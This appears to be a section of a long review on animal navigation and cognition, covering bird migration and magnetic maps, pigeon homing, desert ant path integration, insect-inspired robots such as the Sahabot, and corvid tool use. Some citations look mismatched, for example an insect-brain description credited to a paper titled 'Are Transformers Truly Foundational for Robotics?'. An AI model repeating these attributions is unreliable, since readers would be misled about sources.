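An inherited heading can send a bird on a poor route. Streaked shearwaters are seabirds that use energy from the wind over the waves to fly, so they usually avoid flying over land. Adults leaving their Japanese breeding sites go around the land, but juveniles on their first migration fly straight across Honshu, Japan's largest island. The deflationary answer depends on this kind of rigidity.

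A routine can also include a response to particular surroundings, such as the horizontal field lines at the magnetic equator. Beyond that point, a bird with an inclination compass needs a new rule. Researchers kept garden warblers in a horizontal field for two days, as if they were crossing, and then tested them in the natural field in Germany. Control birds headed south (169°), while treated birds headed north (353°). The treated birds had apparently switched from "towards the equator" to "towards the pole", which would have kept them going south in the southern hemisphere. A single trigger might therefore take a warbler across the equator without the bird knowing where it was. But when researchers recently tried a similar treatment on marsh warblers and spotted flycatchers, the birds didn't switch.

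Some young birds do correct their course, which a clock-and-compass programme alone can't explain. Researchers moved young cuckoos 1,800 km east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia, and the birds returned to their species' normal route. Cuckoos grow up in the nests of other species, so their parents can't have shown them the way. Young whitethroats, garden warblers and willow warblers also corrected their course after being moved about 1,100 km from Denmark to the Faroe Islands.

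To explain such cases, Chernetsov and Utvenko suggest that young birds inherit a series of "beacons", meaning reactions to magnetic or other conditions at certain points on the route. In one experiment, young thrush nightingales in Sweden put on more fat in a magnetic field like northern Egypt's, where they would normally be about to cross the Sahara. When the same group later repeated the test, the effect appeared again in early August but not in the second half of the month, when all the birds put on plenty of fat. Northern wheatears, by contrast, fattened less in a field that simulated progress along their route.

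These results don't fit together well, and researchers outside the original groups have often not repeated them. If the beacons are real, a first-time migrant follows something like a list of conditional rules, such as "eat more when the field is like this". These rules would let the bird cope with more situations than a heading alone would, but they would still come from evolution.

### Following older birds

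Migrating birds can follow other birds instead of their inherited heading. Before the Second World War, the German ornithologist Ernst Schüz hand-raised white storks from East Prussia, where storks migrate south-east, and released them further west, where storks migrate south-west. The birds he released early joined the local storks and went south-west with them, while those he released after the locals had left took a more easterly course.

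A whooping crane's route can depend heavily on older birds. Mueller, O'Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Social Learning of Migratory Performance*, analysed eight years of flights in a reintroduced North American population. Breeders had raised all the cranes in captivity, and pilots in ultralight aircraft had led each bird on its first migration. The cranes made later journeys without the aircraft, alone or in groups. They kept closer to a straight line when an older bird was with them, and seven years of experience improved accuracy by 38 per cent. The team found no effect of genetic relatedness.

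People had taught these cranes their route. A population that learns from its older members can take up a new route within a generation, while one that relies on inherited headings changes route only as natural selection alters those headings. But a young crane without a guide lacks much of what it needs to navigate, because its skill depends on its companions as well as on its own senses and brain.

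### The magnetic map of the reed warbler

An adult that corrects its course alone must be detecting something that differs between places. To fix its position, it needs at least two quantities that change in different directions, as latitude and longitude do. *No evidence for the use of magnetic declination for migratory navigation* (Chernetsov, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2020) explains why longitude is harder to determine. The height of the celestial pole and the slope of the magnetic field both give latitude. Sailors couldn't measure longitude accurately until the eighteenth century, when clocks that kept good time at sea let them compare local time with home time. Birds don't seem to make this comparison.

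Birds moved off course may use declination, the angle between magnetic north and true north, which varies from east to west across much of the world. A bird could detect it by comparing its magnetic compass with the stars. The total strength of the field, like inclination, varies mostly from north to south.

Researchers can test a magnetic map without moving the bird by using coils to surround its cage with the magnetic field of a distant place, which they call a virtual displacement. Most of this work uses the Eurasian reed warbler, a small songbird that winters in Africa. *Migratory Reed Warblers Need Intact Trigeminal Nerves* describes how researchers first moved birds physically, 1,000 km east from the Baltic coast to the Moscow region. The birds had been heading north-east, but after the move they headed north-northwest, towards their breeding range. According to *Magnetic maps in animal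 navigation*, other birds that stayed on the coast reacted in the same way when the coils gave them the field of a place 1,000 km to the east, even though the sky and the smells around them were still those of the coast.

These warblers could already have encountered each of the simulated magnetic values on their travels, though not in that combination. In *Navigation by extrapolation of geomagnetic cues in a migratory songbird*, Kishkinev, Packmor and colleagues therefore simulated a place well outside the species' range. They caught experienced reed warblers at Lake Neusiedl in Austria, where the birds head south-east in autumn, and used magnetic coils to reproduce the field at Neftekamsk, about 2,700 km to the north-east in Russia. The birds turned south-west, towards their normal migration corridor. When the team changed only the declination, the birds kept roughly to their original course.

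In *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination*, Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues (2024) changed inclination and declination but left the field's strength alone, producing a combination of values found nowhere on Earth. They tested 21 reed warblers, and the 12 that gave usable headings in both the natural and altered fields turned west in the altered one. Either two matching cues are enough to override a third, or reed warblers don't use field strength for their map.

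The table gives the average headings, measured clockwise from true north.

| Birds | What researchers changed | Natural field | Changed field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed warblers, Austria (Kishkinev and colleagues) | All three quantities | 133° | 228° |
| Reed warblers, Austria (Kishkinev and colleagues) | Declination only | 113° | 142° (no significant change) |
| Reed warblers, Austria (Packmor and colleagues) | Inclination and declination | 169° | 266° |
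| Adult robins, Baltic coast (Chernetsov and colleagues) | Declination only | 295° | 266° (no significant change) |
| Adult garden warblers, Baltic coast (Chernetsov and colleagues) | Declination only | 198° | 197° (no significant change) |

The results for declination are the most puzzling. In an earlier experiment on the Baltic coast, Chernetsov's team changed only the declination, by 8.5 degrees. Adult reed warblers turned by 151 degrees, as if they were in Scotland, and young ones became disoriented. Kishkinev and colleagues suggest that the Baltic birds could make sense of the new value because it fitted a plausible location, while the Austrian birds ignored a value that didn't fit.

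This doesn't explain why robins and garden warblers failed to react on the same coast. Garden warblers there take nearly the same route to Africa as reed warblers, so declination ought to be just as useful to them. They may give more weight to smell or other cues. (The test could reliably detect only shifts of about 80 degrees or more, so it could have missed a small correction.)

The magnetic map may also rely on a different sensor from the compass. In *Magnetic map navigation in a migratory songbird requires trigeminal input*, researchers cut a branch of the trigeminal nerve in 22 reed warblers and gave another 27 a sham operation. The warblers needed the intact nerve to respond to the virtual displacement, although robins with a cut trigeminal nerve had kept their magnetic compass. Packmor and colleagues add that the compass in the eye can probably resolve inclination only to within 3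 to 5 degrees. If the Earth's field were like a simple bar magnet's, inclination at Austrian latitudes would change by about three quarters of a degree for each degree of latitude. An error of 3 degrees would then put a bird's estimated position off by about 440 km.

Other researchers doubt that birds use a magnetic map at all. *Sense of doubt* points out that a virtual displacement can match more than one place, so the cues may not indicate the location the experimenters intended. *A new data-driven paradigm for the study of avian migratory navigation*, published in 2025, reports that nobody has found evidence for a magnetic map in the tracks of free-flying birds, and that its own comparison of GPS tracks with real magnetic data made such a strategy look highly unlikely. The cage experiments could still be right about what a reed warbler can do. A caged bird may rely on magnetic cues far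 more when only those cues have changed than a free bird does when it can see the landscape below.

### One number as a stop sign

A bird may need very little information to find the same reed bed every spring. In *Magnetic stop signs signal a European songbird's arrival at the breeding site*, Wynn, Padget and colleagues studied nearly a century of reed warbler ringing records. The Earth's magnetic field drifts slightly from year to year. According to the University of Oxford's *Songbirds use the Earth’s magnetic field as a stop sign during migration*, the team used data from nearly 18,000 birds and found that the places they returned to moved with the field.

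Inclination gave the best match. Wynn's team proposes that a warbler learns the inclination at its home site before it leaves, then in spring follows an inherited return heading and stops at the first place with that inclination. Many places share the value, but only one of them lies along the bird's heading. Wynn calls the method "cognitively pretty simple" because the bird doesn't have to know how inclination varies around the world (quoted in Duncombe, 2022, *Magnetic stop signs show birds the way home*).

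The evidence is a correlation, and Wynn told Inverse that it lacks laboratory experiments. Even so, the proposal is a reason not to infer from an accurate arrival that a bird has a map. One remembered number and an inherited direction could be enough for a bird that stays on course. They wouldn't explain why reed warblers changed their heading after researchers moved them to the Moscow region. Birds may therefore use a simpler method for a normal spring migration than for recovering from a large displacement.

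### Maps made of smells

Homing pigeons seem to have a different kind of map. *Stage-Associated Reorganization of Epidural ECoG Functional Networks During Pigeon Homing Flight* (2026) credits Floriano Papi and colleagues with proposing that pigeons navigate by smell. A young pigeon at its loft learns which smells arrive on which winds. For example, the smell of pine might be strongest when the wind blows from the north. If the bird later smells much stronger pine somewhere else, it is probably north of home and should fly south. This gives the bird the direction of home but not the distance.

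The main evidence that birds use smell to navigate comes from pigeons that can't smell. They home poorly from unfamiliar places but about as well as other pigeons from familiar ones, as *Distant Landmarks Used for Navigation by Homing Pigeons* summarises. It is therefore unlikely that the treatment that removed their sense of smell merely made them unwell. Smell also matters in some other birds. Packmor and colleagues cite work on grey catbirds in which loss of smell disrupted the birds' ability to correct for being moved off course, while a magnetic treatment did not.

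In the 2026 pigeon study, researchers tried to remove smells and nearby landmarks at the same time. They trained ten pigeons to fly home from two sites, 12 km and 17 km from the loft, then released them from a light aircraft about 400 metres above those sites, over thick fog. When the Alps were visible, the birds flew for about 20 minutes and covered 96 per cent of the distance home. When the mountains were hidden, they came down through the fog within four minutes, after making almost no progress. The sun and the magnetic field were available in both conditions.

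The authors conclude that distant landmarks, and not magnetic cues, guided the birds. The first half of this is convincing. The second half applies only to short distances: over 17 km the inclination would change by about a tenth of a degree, so a magnetic map good enough to correct for a thousand kilometres might still be useless there. (The paper also gives 2014 for the training and 2024 for the fog flights, which can't both be right for birds aged 12 to 18 months.)

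Pigeons may need to fly from a place to learn about it. Morford, Gagliardo and colleagues (2024), in *Homing pigeon navigational ontogeny*, took pigeons to a new site, let them sense its cues and brought them back without releasing them. The next day, they released the same birds there alongside controls and found no evidence that the earlier visit had helped. A negative result from one exposure is weak evidence, but it suggests that learning the map, like using it, may be an embodied skill.

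### Is extrapolation abstract?

The deflationary answer fits a starling in its first autumn much better than it fits the same bird a year later. After being moved, the young starling holds a course that leads to the wrong country. Once it has learned where it spends the winter, it can change course to get there, so it must have some representation of the place.

Kishkinev's reed warblers seem to go a step further, because they reacted sensibly to magnetic values they had never encountered. A warbler could work out its approximate coordinates by extending the pattern it learned in Europe and Africa. Or it could follow a rule of thumb and, when a quantity is higher than ever before, fly in the direction in which that quantity normally falls. At the simulated Neftekamsk, the bird would take one quantity to mean "too far north" and another to mean "too far east". If it gave them equal weight,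 it would fly south-west, at 225°.

The two Austrian experiments don't settle which method the birds used. When Kishkinev's team changed all three quantities, the average heading was 228°, almost exactly what the rule predicts. When Packmor's team changed two of them, it was 266°, the direction straight back to the capture site. But the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 196° to 265° and 225° to 307°. Simulating several places would be a better test. If the simulated site were far to the east and only slightly north, a bird using coordinates should head nearly west, while one using the equal-weight rule should still head south-west.

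Even the rule of thumb requires some abstraction. The bird has to remember the range of values it has met and which way each one increases, then apply this to a case outside the range. A hiker who has never been above the snow line can reason in the same way that deeper snow than she has ever seen means she should go down. The warbler has learned a relationship, not just a list of places. That relationship may be fairly complicated if Packmor and colleagues are right that birds can discount one cue when it conflicts with two others.

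This is still far from abstract problem-solving in the full sense. As far as anyone knows, the warbler can apply what it has learned only to its own position and only through its own senses. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* sets a higher standard even for a cognitive map, requiring the animal to represent several locations in one coordinate system so that it can work out a path between any two. The displacement experiments test only whether a bird can get back to its route or to the destination it already had, not whether it has such a map.

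## Desert ants and the robots modelled on insects

Much of the argument about cognitive maps concerns insects, which are easier than songbirds to catch, move and follow. The favourite subject is *Cataglyphis*, a desert ant whose brain weighs about a tenth of a milligram. It has almost no landmarks to steer by on the salt pans of North Africa, yet *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports foraging trips of up to 1,200 m. The ant wanders until it finds food, then runs straight home.

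### Adding up a walk

A desert ant finds its way home by path integration, keeping a running estimate of the direction and distance to its nest by adding up its own movements. Suppose an ant walks 30 m east, 40 m north and 10 m west. It has walked 80 m and is now 20 m east and 40 m north of the nest. By Pythagoras, the straight-line distance home is √(20² + 40²) ≈ 44.7 m, on a bearing of about 207 degrees, or roughly south-south-west. For a winding path made of short stretches, each with length d and bearing θ, the ant's position is Σ d sin θ east and Σ d cos θ north of the nest.

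If an experimenter picks the ant up at the food and carries it 100 m east, the sum doesn't change, because the ant's legs haven't moved. The ant runs 44.7 m on the same bearing and ends up 100 m east of the nest. If it had known where it was, it would have run 126 m on a bearing of about 252 degrees. Young starlings moved to Switzerland missed their wintering grounds in much the same way, but they were following an inherited heading, whereas the ant worked out its course from a walk it had just taken.

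Real ants behave like this even over short distances. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* describes ants that fed only 125 cm from their nest. When researchers moved them 50 cm sideways, they first ran towards where the nest would have been, for about 50 to 65 cm on average, and only then curved towards the real one. *Cataglyphis* can persist in the wrong direction even when it starts at the nest. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which ants were carried from a feeder directly to the nest entrance. Nestmates were running in and out and the nest's smell was all around, but the ants hurried away in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder, because the sum returns to zero only when the ant goes inside.

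Errors also add up. If the compass is wrong by 5 degrees, our ant misses the nest by about 4 m, and the entrance is a small hole in the ground. The ant therefore searches in loops around where the nest should be.

The ant finds its direction mainly from the sun and polarised skylight. Scattered sunlight vibrates mostly in one direction, which varies across the sky in a pattern centred on the sun, so the ant can steer by a patch of blue sky. Insects must also allow for the sun's movement during the day. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, describes honeybees that researchers raised in an incubator and exposed to the sun only in the late afternoon. These bees behaved as if the sun stayed due east all morning and switched to due west around noon. They had inherited a rough template, which experience normally adjusts to the local sky.

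### Ants on stilts

How the ant measures distance remained unknown for much longer. It might use the energy it spends, the time it takes, the movement of the ground across its eyes (optic flow) or the number of steps. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the last idea, proposed in 1904, by changing the length of ants' legs.

They trained ants to walk 10 m along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they caught the ants and either glued pig bristles to their legs to make stilts or cut the legs short to make stumps. They then gave each ant a piece of food, put the ant in a parallel channel to run home, and recorded where it began pacing back and forth, as ants do when they search for the nest. They repeated the test after the altered ants had gone back into the nest and walked out to the feeder again.

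| Legs | Legs altered at the feeder | Same altered legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The table gives median distances for 25 ants in each group. The ants in the middle column walked out on normal legs and came back on altered ones. Those on stilts overshot and those on stumps stopped short, as expected if they took as many strides home as they had taken out. The ants in the last column made both journeys on the same legs and searched in about the right place, so injury is unlikely to explain the errors.

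The other explanations fit the evidence less well. Ants judge distance accurately whatever load they carry, which counts against the idea that they measure it by the energy they use. If they timed their runs, the ants on stilts would have stopped too soon, at about 9.5 m, because they walked at 0.29 metres per second instead of the normal 0.31. Optic flow has a small effect. If ants relied on it alone, a misleading pattern beneath them in an earlier experiment should have stretched a 10 m run to 26 m, but they ran 11.24 m.

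Stilts, however, lengthened the average stride by only 14 per cent, from 13.0 to 14.8 mm. That increase alone predicts a run of about 11.6 m, but the ants ran 15.3 m. The team raised the prediction to 14.25 m by assuming that the ants ran faster and so took longer strides, but the assumed speed was well above the measured one. The result for stumps agreed better with the measured strides.

"Step counter" is therefore a loose description, because nobody thinks the ant literally counts. *The desert ant odometer* (2007) calls the mechanism a stride integrator that takes account of stride length and walking speed. According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, the ants also have a separate odometer based on optic flow, and it isn't clear how the two interact.

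This is embodied skill in a literal sense, since the ant measures distance in its own strides and altering its legs changes the measurement. But the same experiment is also evidence for a representation. The team altered the ants' legs, with glue or scissors, after the ants had reached the feeder. Something the ants had stored on the way out survived the operation and determined how many strides they took on the way back.

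### Gallistel's argument for a stored sum

Gallistel, a psychologist who thinks of the brain as a computing organ much as Newell and Simon did, builds a general argument on this. To add the latest movement to the total, the brain must have stored the total in a form it can add to, and the total must not decay over time. If it did, the home vector of an ant that sat still would shrink, as if the nest were moving towards it.

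Gallistel argues against the associative view of learning, in which experience rewires the brain to produce better behaviour without the brain computing any description of the world. An association might link a landmark to a left turn, but Gallistel says nobody has proposed how a pattern of associations could specify a location in a form that the brain can use in a calculation. The ant's return home seems especially hard for the associative view to explain, because the ant may never have walked that route before and still gets it right the first time.

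From this, Gallistel infers that brains contain a read–write memory, functionally like a computer's, that neuroscientists haven't found. He draws a comparison with nineteenth-century physics, when Lord Kelvin argued that the sun couldn't be as old as Darwin and the geologists needed because no known process could have kept it hot for so long. Physicists later discovered radioactivity, a source of energy Kelvin hadn't known about. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing behavioural evidence because the mechanism is missing, but it doesn't show that the mechanism will look like a memory register. The ant needs to keep a quantity and update it, which is possible without a register, as when a bucket collects water from a tap.

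### A shortcut without a map

Cruse and Wehner (2011) are often on the opposite side of this debate. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, they deny that the ant combines everything it knows into one map, though they don't deny that it stores vectors. They simulated an insect controlled by a network of separate memories to show that a single map isn't necessary.

The part of the network that does path integration holds a *current vector*, which gives the insect's position relative to the nest, and a stored *reference vector* for each known feeding site. Other memories link a familiar landmark to a direction of travel. A set of "motivation" units determines which memories are active, depending on whether the insect is heading out or home and which food it is after. The active memories compete, and usually one sets the course. No memory can access another's contents, and the network doesn't store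 where the landmarks are relative to each other.

Even so, the simulated insect takes shortcuts. Suppose food A is where our ant found it, 20 m east and 40 m north of the nest, and food B is 50 m due east of the nest. The ant has visited each from the nest but has never walked between them. When it finds A empty, its motivation to visit A drops and its motivation to visit B takes over. The path integrator subtracts the current vector (20, 40) from the reference vector for B (50, 0), which gives 30 m east and 40 m south. The ant heads straight for B, 50 m away on a bearing of 143 degrees. It doesn't have to compare its memories of A and B, because the path integrator already holds its current position from the walk to A.

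Collett, Collett and Wehner, in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, had already reported that real ants use path integration to return to food as well as to the nest, in effect by subtracting vectors. Voegeli and colleagues tested whether ants could take a shortcut from one feeder to another. They trained ants to visit two feeders in channels 45 degrees apart, 4.5 m and 5.7 m from the nest. They then removed the food from feeder A and opened a new channel that ran past it, extending equally far towards the position of B, 4.1 m away, and in the opposite direction. The channel walls hid all landmarks. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side. Ants that knew only feeder A split almost evenly between the two sides, 8 to 9.

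Two thirds is a modest majority, but where the ants searched makes the result more convincing. The channel walls let them see only a strip of sky, which distorts their compass by a known amount that depends on the time of day. The team calculated where B would seem to be with this distortion, and the ants' searches peaked nearer to that place than to B's true position. This is hard to explain unless the ants were using stored vectors. The experiments took place in 2005, and Voegeli and colleagues describe them as the first demonstration in any insect of a novel shortcut by path integration alone.

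Cruse and Wehner also propose a test that could count against their model. An experimenter would catch the ant as it leaves the nest, while its current vector is still zero, and carry it to the empty feeder at A. An ant with a map could recognise the place, work out the route to B and go there, but an ant controlled by the network would subtract zero from B's vector and run 50 m due east, missing B by 44.7 m.

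### Do bees have a map?

For a long time, many researchers treated taking a new shortcut as the sign that an animal has a cognitive map. The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose rats learned a roundabout route to food and then, given a choice of paths radiating from one point, took the one that led straight to it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that only about 17 per cent of the available studies with this maze, including the original, show a significant preference for the shortcut. Tolman's maze also had a bright light behind the food, so the rats might have headed for the light. A famous 1986 claim that honeybees take new shortcuts between feeding sites had a similar problem, since later teams could repeat the result only when prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other.

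Better evidence came when Randolf Menzel and colleagues tracked honeybees by radar. They caught bees at a feeder and released them somewhere else. The bees flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder, found no hive and began to search in widening loops. Then, from various points, most of them flew straight home, and some flew to the feeder first. Menzel's team concluded that the bees had located themselves on a map. Cruse and Wehner's simulated bee does something similar by following directions linked to familiar landmarks. To explain the bees that went via the feeder, Cruse and Wehner have to assume that the motivation to fly out alternates with the motivation to fly home, and they admit that they can't say why the motivation to fly out would be active at all.

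A later experiment by Menzel's group, which Gallistel considers impressive, is harder to explain away. Bees knew one feeding site from their own flights and another only from the waggle dances of other bees, which signal the direction and distance of food. When the first site was empty, some bees flew directly to the second, which they had never visited. Path integration could explain this if bees can use a vector learned from a dance in the same way as one stored from their own flights. But the bees took the shortcut only when the angle between the two sites, as seen from the hive, was small enough, and Cruse and Wehner's network does not obviously account for that limit. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, proposes that bees store views of the landscape with their compass directions, and that these views form a network of places.

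Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, suggest that bees remember something between a map and a set of separate routes. They let bumblebees walk from their hive to a feeder in the middle of a featureless round arena, under a lamp that imitated polarised skylight. After three days they turned the light pattern by 90 degrees and carried some bees straight to the feeder, so these bees had no outward walk to add up. The bees still ran in straight lines, mostly along the axis where the hive would have been under the old pattern, so they must have been using a home vector from long-term memory.

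In another experiment, bees first learned to get home under the turned pattern, and only then did the team carry them to the feeder. Most of their runs now followed the new axis, but they also searched the old location a little. The old memory hadn't gone, so the bees had at least two home vectors in store. (Polarised light looks the same after half a turn, so the experiments could show only which axis a bee used. The last one involved 13 bees.)

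If a bee can attach a home vector to each familiar place, it can get from one place to another by subtracting their vectors. Patel and colleagues call this a "vector map". It would let the bee pass Cruse and Wehner's test without any central map, so a pass could rule out Cruse and Wehner's network but couldn't by itself establish a map in the classical sense. Patel and colleagues have shown that the components exist, but not yet that a bee combines them. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* reports a recent field test in which honeybees had to go through an angled tunnel at the start of a trip, and their direction was recorded when they came out. The test is useful evidence that the food vector outlasts a detour, but all the rival accounts allow for such a vector.

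*Unpacking the navigation toolbox* also treats the vector map as an intermediate kind of representation. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Everyone in this debate accepts that insects store vectors, but how freely insects can combine them remains open. Cruse and Wehner's criterion is whether an animal can use a memory outside the context in which it learned it, an ability close to what this report means by abstract problem-solving.

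### How an insect brain could store a vector

The ant most likely keeps its running sum in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain where neurons that carry heading and speed converge. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, describe one part of it that processes polarised skylight and feeds a *ring attractor*, a ring of connected neurons in which one patch is active at a time. The patch moves round the ring as the insect turns, like the needle of a compass.

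In 2017, Thomas Stone, Barbara Webb, Stanley Heinze and colleagues proposed in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain* how the same region could do the adding. In a simplified version of such a model, each group of cells adds up how far the insect has moved in one compass direction. After the walk in our example, the north group would hold 40, the east group 20, the south group −40 and the west group −20. (Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit would add a constant.) A group with direction φ holds 44.7 cos(φ − 27°). This curve peaks at the ant's direction from the nest, and the height of the peak is the ant's distance from the nest. Another stretch of walking adds another such curve, and the sum has the same form, so the circuit adds vectors without anything like a trigonometric table.

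Researchers can probe the store with drugs and cold. Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, found that chilling damaged the beetles' memory of the way home. *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, by Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues, reports a more selective effect in ants. One possible reason is that every group of cells lost the same proportion of its value. The curve would then shrink, changing the remembered distance, but its peak would stay in the same place, preserving the direction.

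If a model of this sort is right, the brain keeps a running total, as Gallistel argues. But it doesn't need a separate memory to read from and write to, because the cells that hold the total also do the adding.

The circuit evidence is less informative about maps. The model in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* navigates successfully without a map. According to the paper, nobody has found insect cells comparable to the vertebrate hippocampal cells that respond to particular places, although an insect map might use quite different cells. The model also can't recall a vector from a remembered view, which a bee with Patel's vector map would have to do.

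### Brooks's layered robots

Roboticists have studied the same question by building simple machines that do what insects do. The best-known argument for this approach is *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) by Rodney Brooks of MIT. Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense their surroundings well, but very little time after that to produce writing and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an agent can act in a changing world, and that AI researchers should have started with perception and movement instead of reasoning.

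Brooks's robots connected sensing to action in layers, each of which could work without the ones above it, and had no central model of the world. A conventional robot of the time built a description of the room from its sensors, planned a route and then moved. Brooks's slogan was that it is better to use the world as its own model. In a robot called Allen, the bottom layer used sonar to avoid hitting things, and the next made the robot wander. A third layer picked out distant places and headed for them. It could override the wandering while the bottom layer still steered around anyone who walked past.

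Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that went round the lab's offices collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between the fingers. If a person put a can there, the hand gripped it and the arm drew back as usual, because no part of the robot had to record how the can had arrived.

These machines were good evidence that a robot without a map or a plan can get around the kind of cluttered, changing place where symbol-based robots had struggled. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence in general needs no representation, because the robots could sense walls, people and cans whenever they had to deal with them. When Maja Matarić, another of Brooks's students, wanted a layered robot to return to places it had been before, she had it store a map of landmarks and the connections between them. Her robot, Toto, still had no central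 planner.

### A robot cricket and a robot ant

Barbara Webb used robots differently, to test an explanation of a particular animal's behaviour. A female cricket walks towards a male's song and ignores the songs of other species. Webb suspected that a single mechanism could enable the cricket to recognise the song, locate it and walk to it, rather than a separate process for each step.

The cricket's body helps her locate a song. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* (2014) explains that sound reaches her eardrums through tubes in her body as well as from outside, and the waves strengthen or cancel each other depending on where the sound comes from. Her neurons therefore don't have to depend on tiny differences in arrival time. Webb's robot, from the mid-1990s, had two microphones and a circuit that imitated the tubes. It turned towards whichever side responded first at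 the start of each burst of sound. It missed the beginnings of bursts that came so fast they ran together, and it turned too seldom when they came too slowly. It therefore homed in on songs with roughly the right rhythm, although it had no separate part for recognising them.

This proved that the mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour in a real room with echoes and noise. It couldn't prove that crickets work that way, and it now seems that they don't entirely. In 2015, Stefan Schöneich, Konstantinos Kostarakos and Berthold Hedwig described a small circuit in the cricket's brain that responds selectively to the timing of the song's pulses. This circuit serves as a song recogniser, which a robot can do without.

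The Sahabot was a robot version of *Cataglyphis*. Dimitrios Lambrinos, Ralf Möller, Thomas Labhart, Rolf Pfeifer and Rüdiger Wehner built it in Zurich and tested it in the ants' own habitat in Tunisia. Its compass used pairs of light sensors behind polarising filters set at right angles, an arrangement copied from neurons Labhart had found in crickets. Three such pairs, pointing in different directions, were enough to determine the robot's orientation to the polarisation pattern in the sky. Wheel sensors measured distance. The robot drove out along a winding course, added up its movements and drove back to the start. A later version used a camera to find its goal among black cylinders by comparing the current view with a stored one.

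The Sahabot showed that polarised skylight and a measure of distance are enough for path integration outdoors, though a wheeled robot can't show how ants use their strides to measure distance. Its developers were sympathetic to embodied AI, and its cheap, specialised sensors illustrate the strengths of that approach. But the robot got home because its computer stored a home vector as numbers and kept updating them, so it wasn't an example of intelligence without representation.

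### Kirsh's reply and representation-hungry tasks

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same journal volume with *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He granted that a creature with well-tuned senses can do a surprising amount without concepts, but he objected to the idea that this approach could be extended all the way to human intelligence. Taking precautions against a danger that hasn't appeared, predicting what another agent will do, following a recipe, and working out how much paper a parcel needs all depend on things the senses don't currently supply. In Kirsh's view, concepts make some kinds of learning and control possible and others much easier, and they let a creature use what it learned in one situation in a quite different one.

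Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the point more precise in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). They called a task representation-hungry if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or if it requires the agent to respond to something with no simple physical signature. Whether an object is valuable is an example of the second kind, since valuable objects needn't look, sound or feel alike. They complained that opponents of representation chose examples that met neither condition and drew conclusions about cognition as a whole.

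By this standard, Herbert and the cricket robot had easy tasks, because they could sense what they were looking for. Herbert's can is on the desk, and the cricket robot has nothing to follow if the song stops. The ant's task is representation-hungry in the first sense, because the nest is out of sight when the ant turns for home. Kirsh's title puts the insect at the bottom of the scale, but an ant on a salt pan already has to deal with something absent.

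Brooks objected to central models made of symbols, which the rest of the system consults, but he allowed that numbers might pass between parts of his robots. He could therefore reply that a home vector isn't what he was attacking. A more radical critic could add that the vector is just a state of the ant's brain that changes lawfully as it walks, and that calling it a representation explains nothing further. The displaced ant is the best answer to this second objection. It runs 44.7 m across empty ground and then starts searching. The simplest explanation for why it searches there is that its internal state stands for the position of the nest, and that the state is wrong after the move. A state that can be wrong about something absent, and so send the animal to the wrong place, is a representation in the sense used here.

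### Which account the ant supports

The desert ant's navigation supports embodied accounts of its competence. The ant measures distance in its own strides and direction with specialised eyes, and it couldn't use the same brain in the same way with different legs. But its navigation doesn't support the stronger claim that skilled action works without representations. It is the clearest case so far of a skill that depends on both the body and a stored quantity representing something out of reach.

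That doesn't make the ant evidence for Newell and Simon's view, because their symbol systems are far more flexible. The ant's running sum represents a single relation, between the ant and its nest, and Voegeli's ants used their stored food vectors to find food. If bees have a vector map, they can recombine memories more freely than Cruse and Wehner allow, and have a modest form of the flexibility that Kirsh thought concepts provide. Even then, no experiment here suggests that an insect can use its vector arithmetic for anything except navigation.

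## Problem-solving in crows, jays and nutcrackers

If navigation and solving new problems depended on one general ability, bird species that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Warblers and pigeons are famous for navigation, while corvids (crows, ravens, jays and their relatives) are famous for solving laboratory problems unlike anything they meet in the wild. Researchers still disagree about how much corvids understand about those problems, and the answer affects what we can learn from comparing them with migrants.

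### Using one tool to get another

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild. In *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007) put meat in a hole 15 cm deep and gave seven crows a stick only 5 cm long. An 18 cm stick lay behind the bars of a box 1.75 m away, out of reach of a crow's bill, and a second box held a stone. To get the meat, a crow had to use the short stick to pull out the long one, then carry the long one to the hole.

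Four crows got the meat on their first trial, and the other three needed 5, 19 and 23 trials. Six of the seven first used the short stick to probe the box that held the long stick, and only one crow ever probed the box that held the stone. Taylor's team suggested that the crows reasoned by analogy that if a stick can bring food within reach, it can also bring another stick within reach.

But the crows had practised the parts of the task. Each had used the long stick to get meat ten times, and had pulled it out of the box ten times when one end stuck out. They might have joined these habits, which psychologists call chaining. Robert Epstein and colleagues had shown that pigeons can do this. The pigeons learned separately to push a box and to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the box was away from the banana, they pushed it underneath and climbed up. Pigeons that had learned only one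 part never solved the problem.

When Taylor's team swapped the sticks so that the long one lay free, all six crows tested still poked it into the box at first, usually briefly. That looks like habit, although none of them mistakenly took the short stick to the meat.

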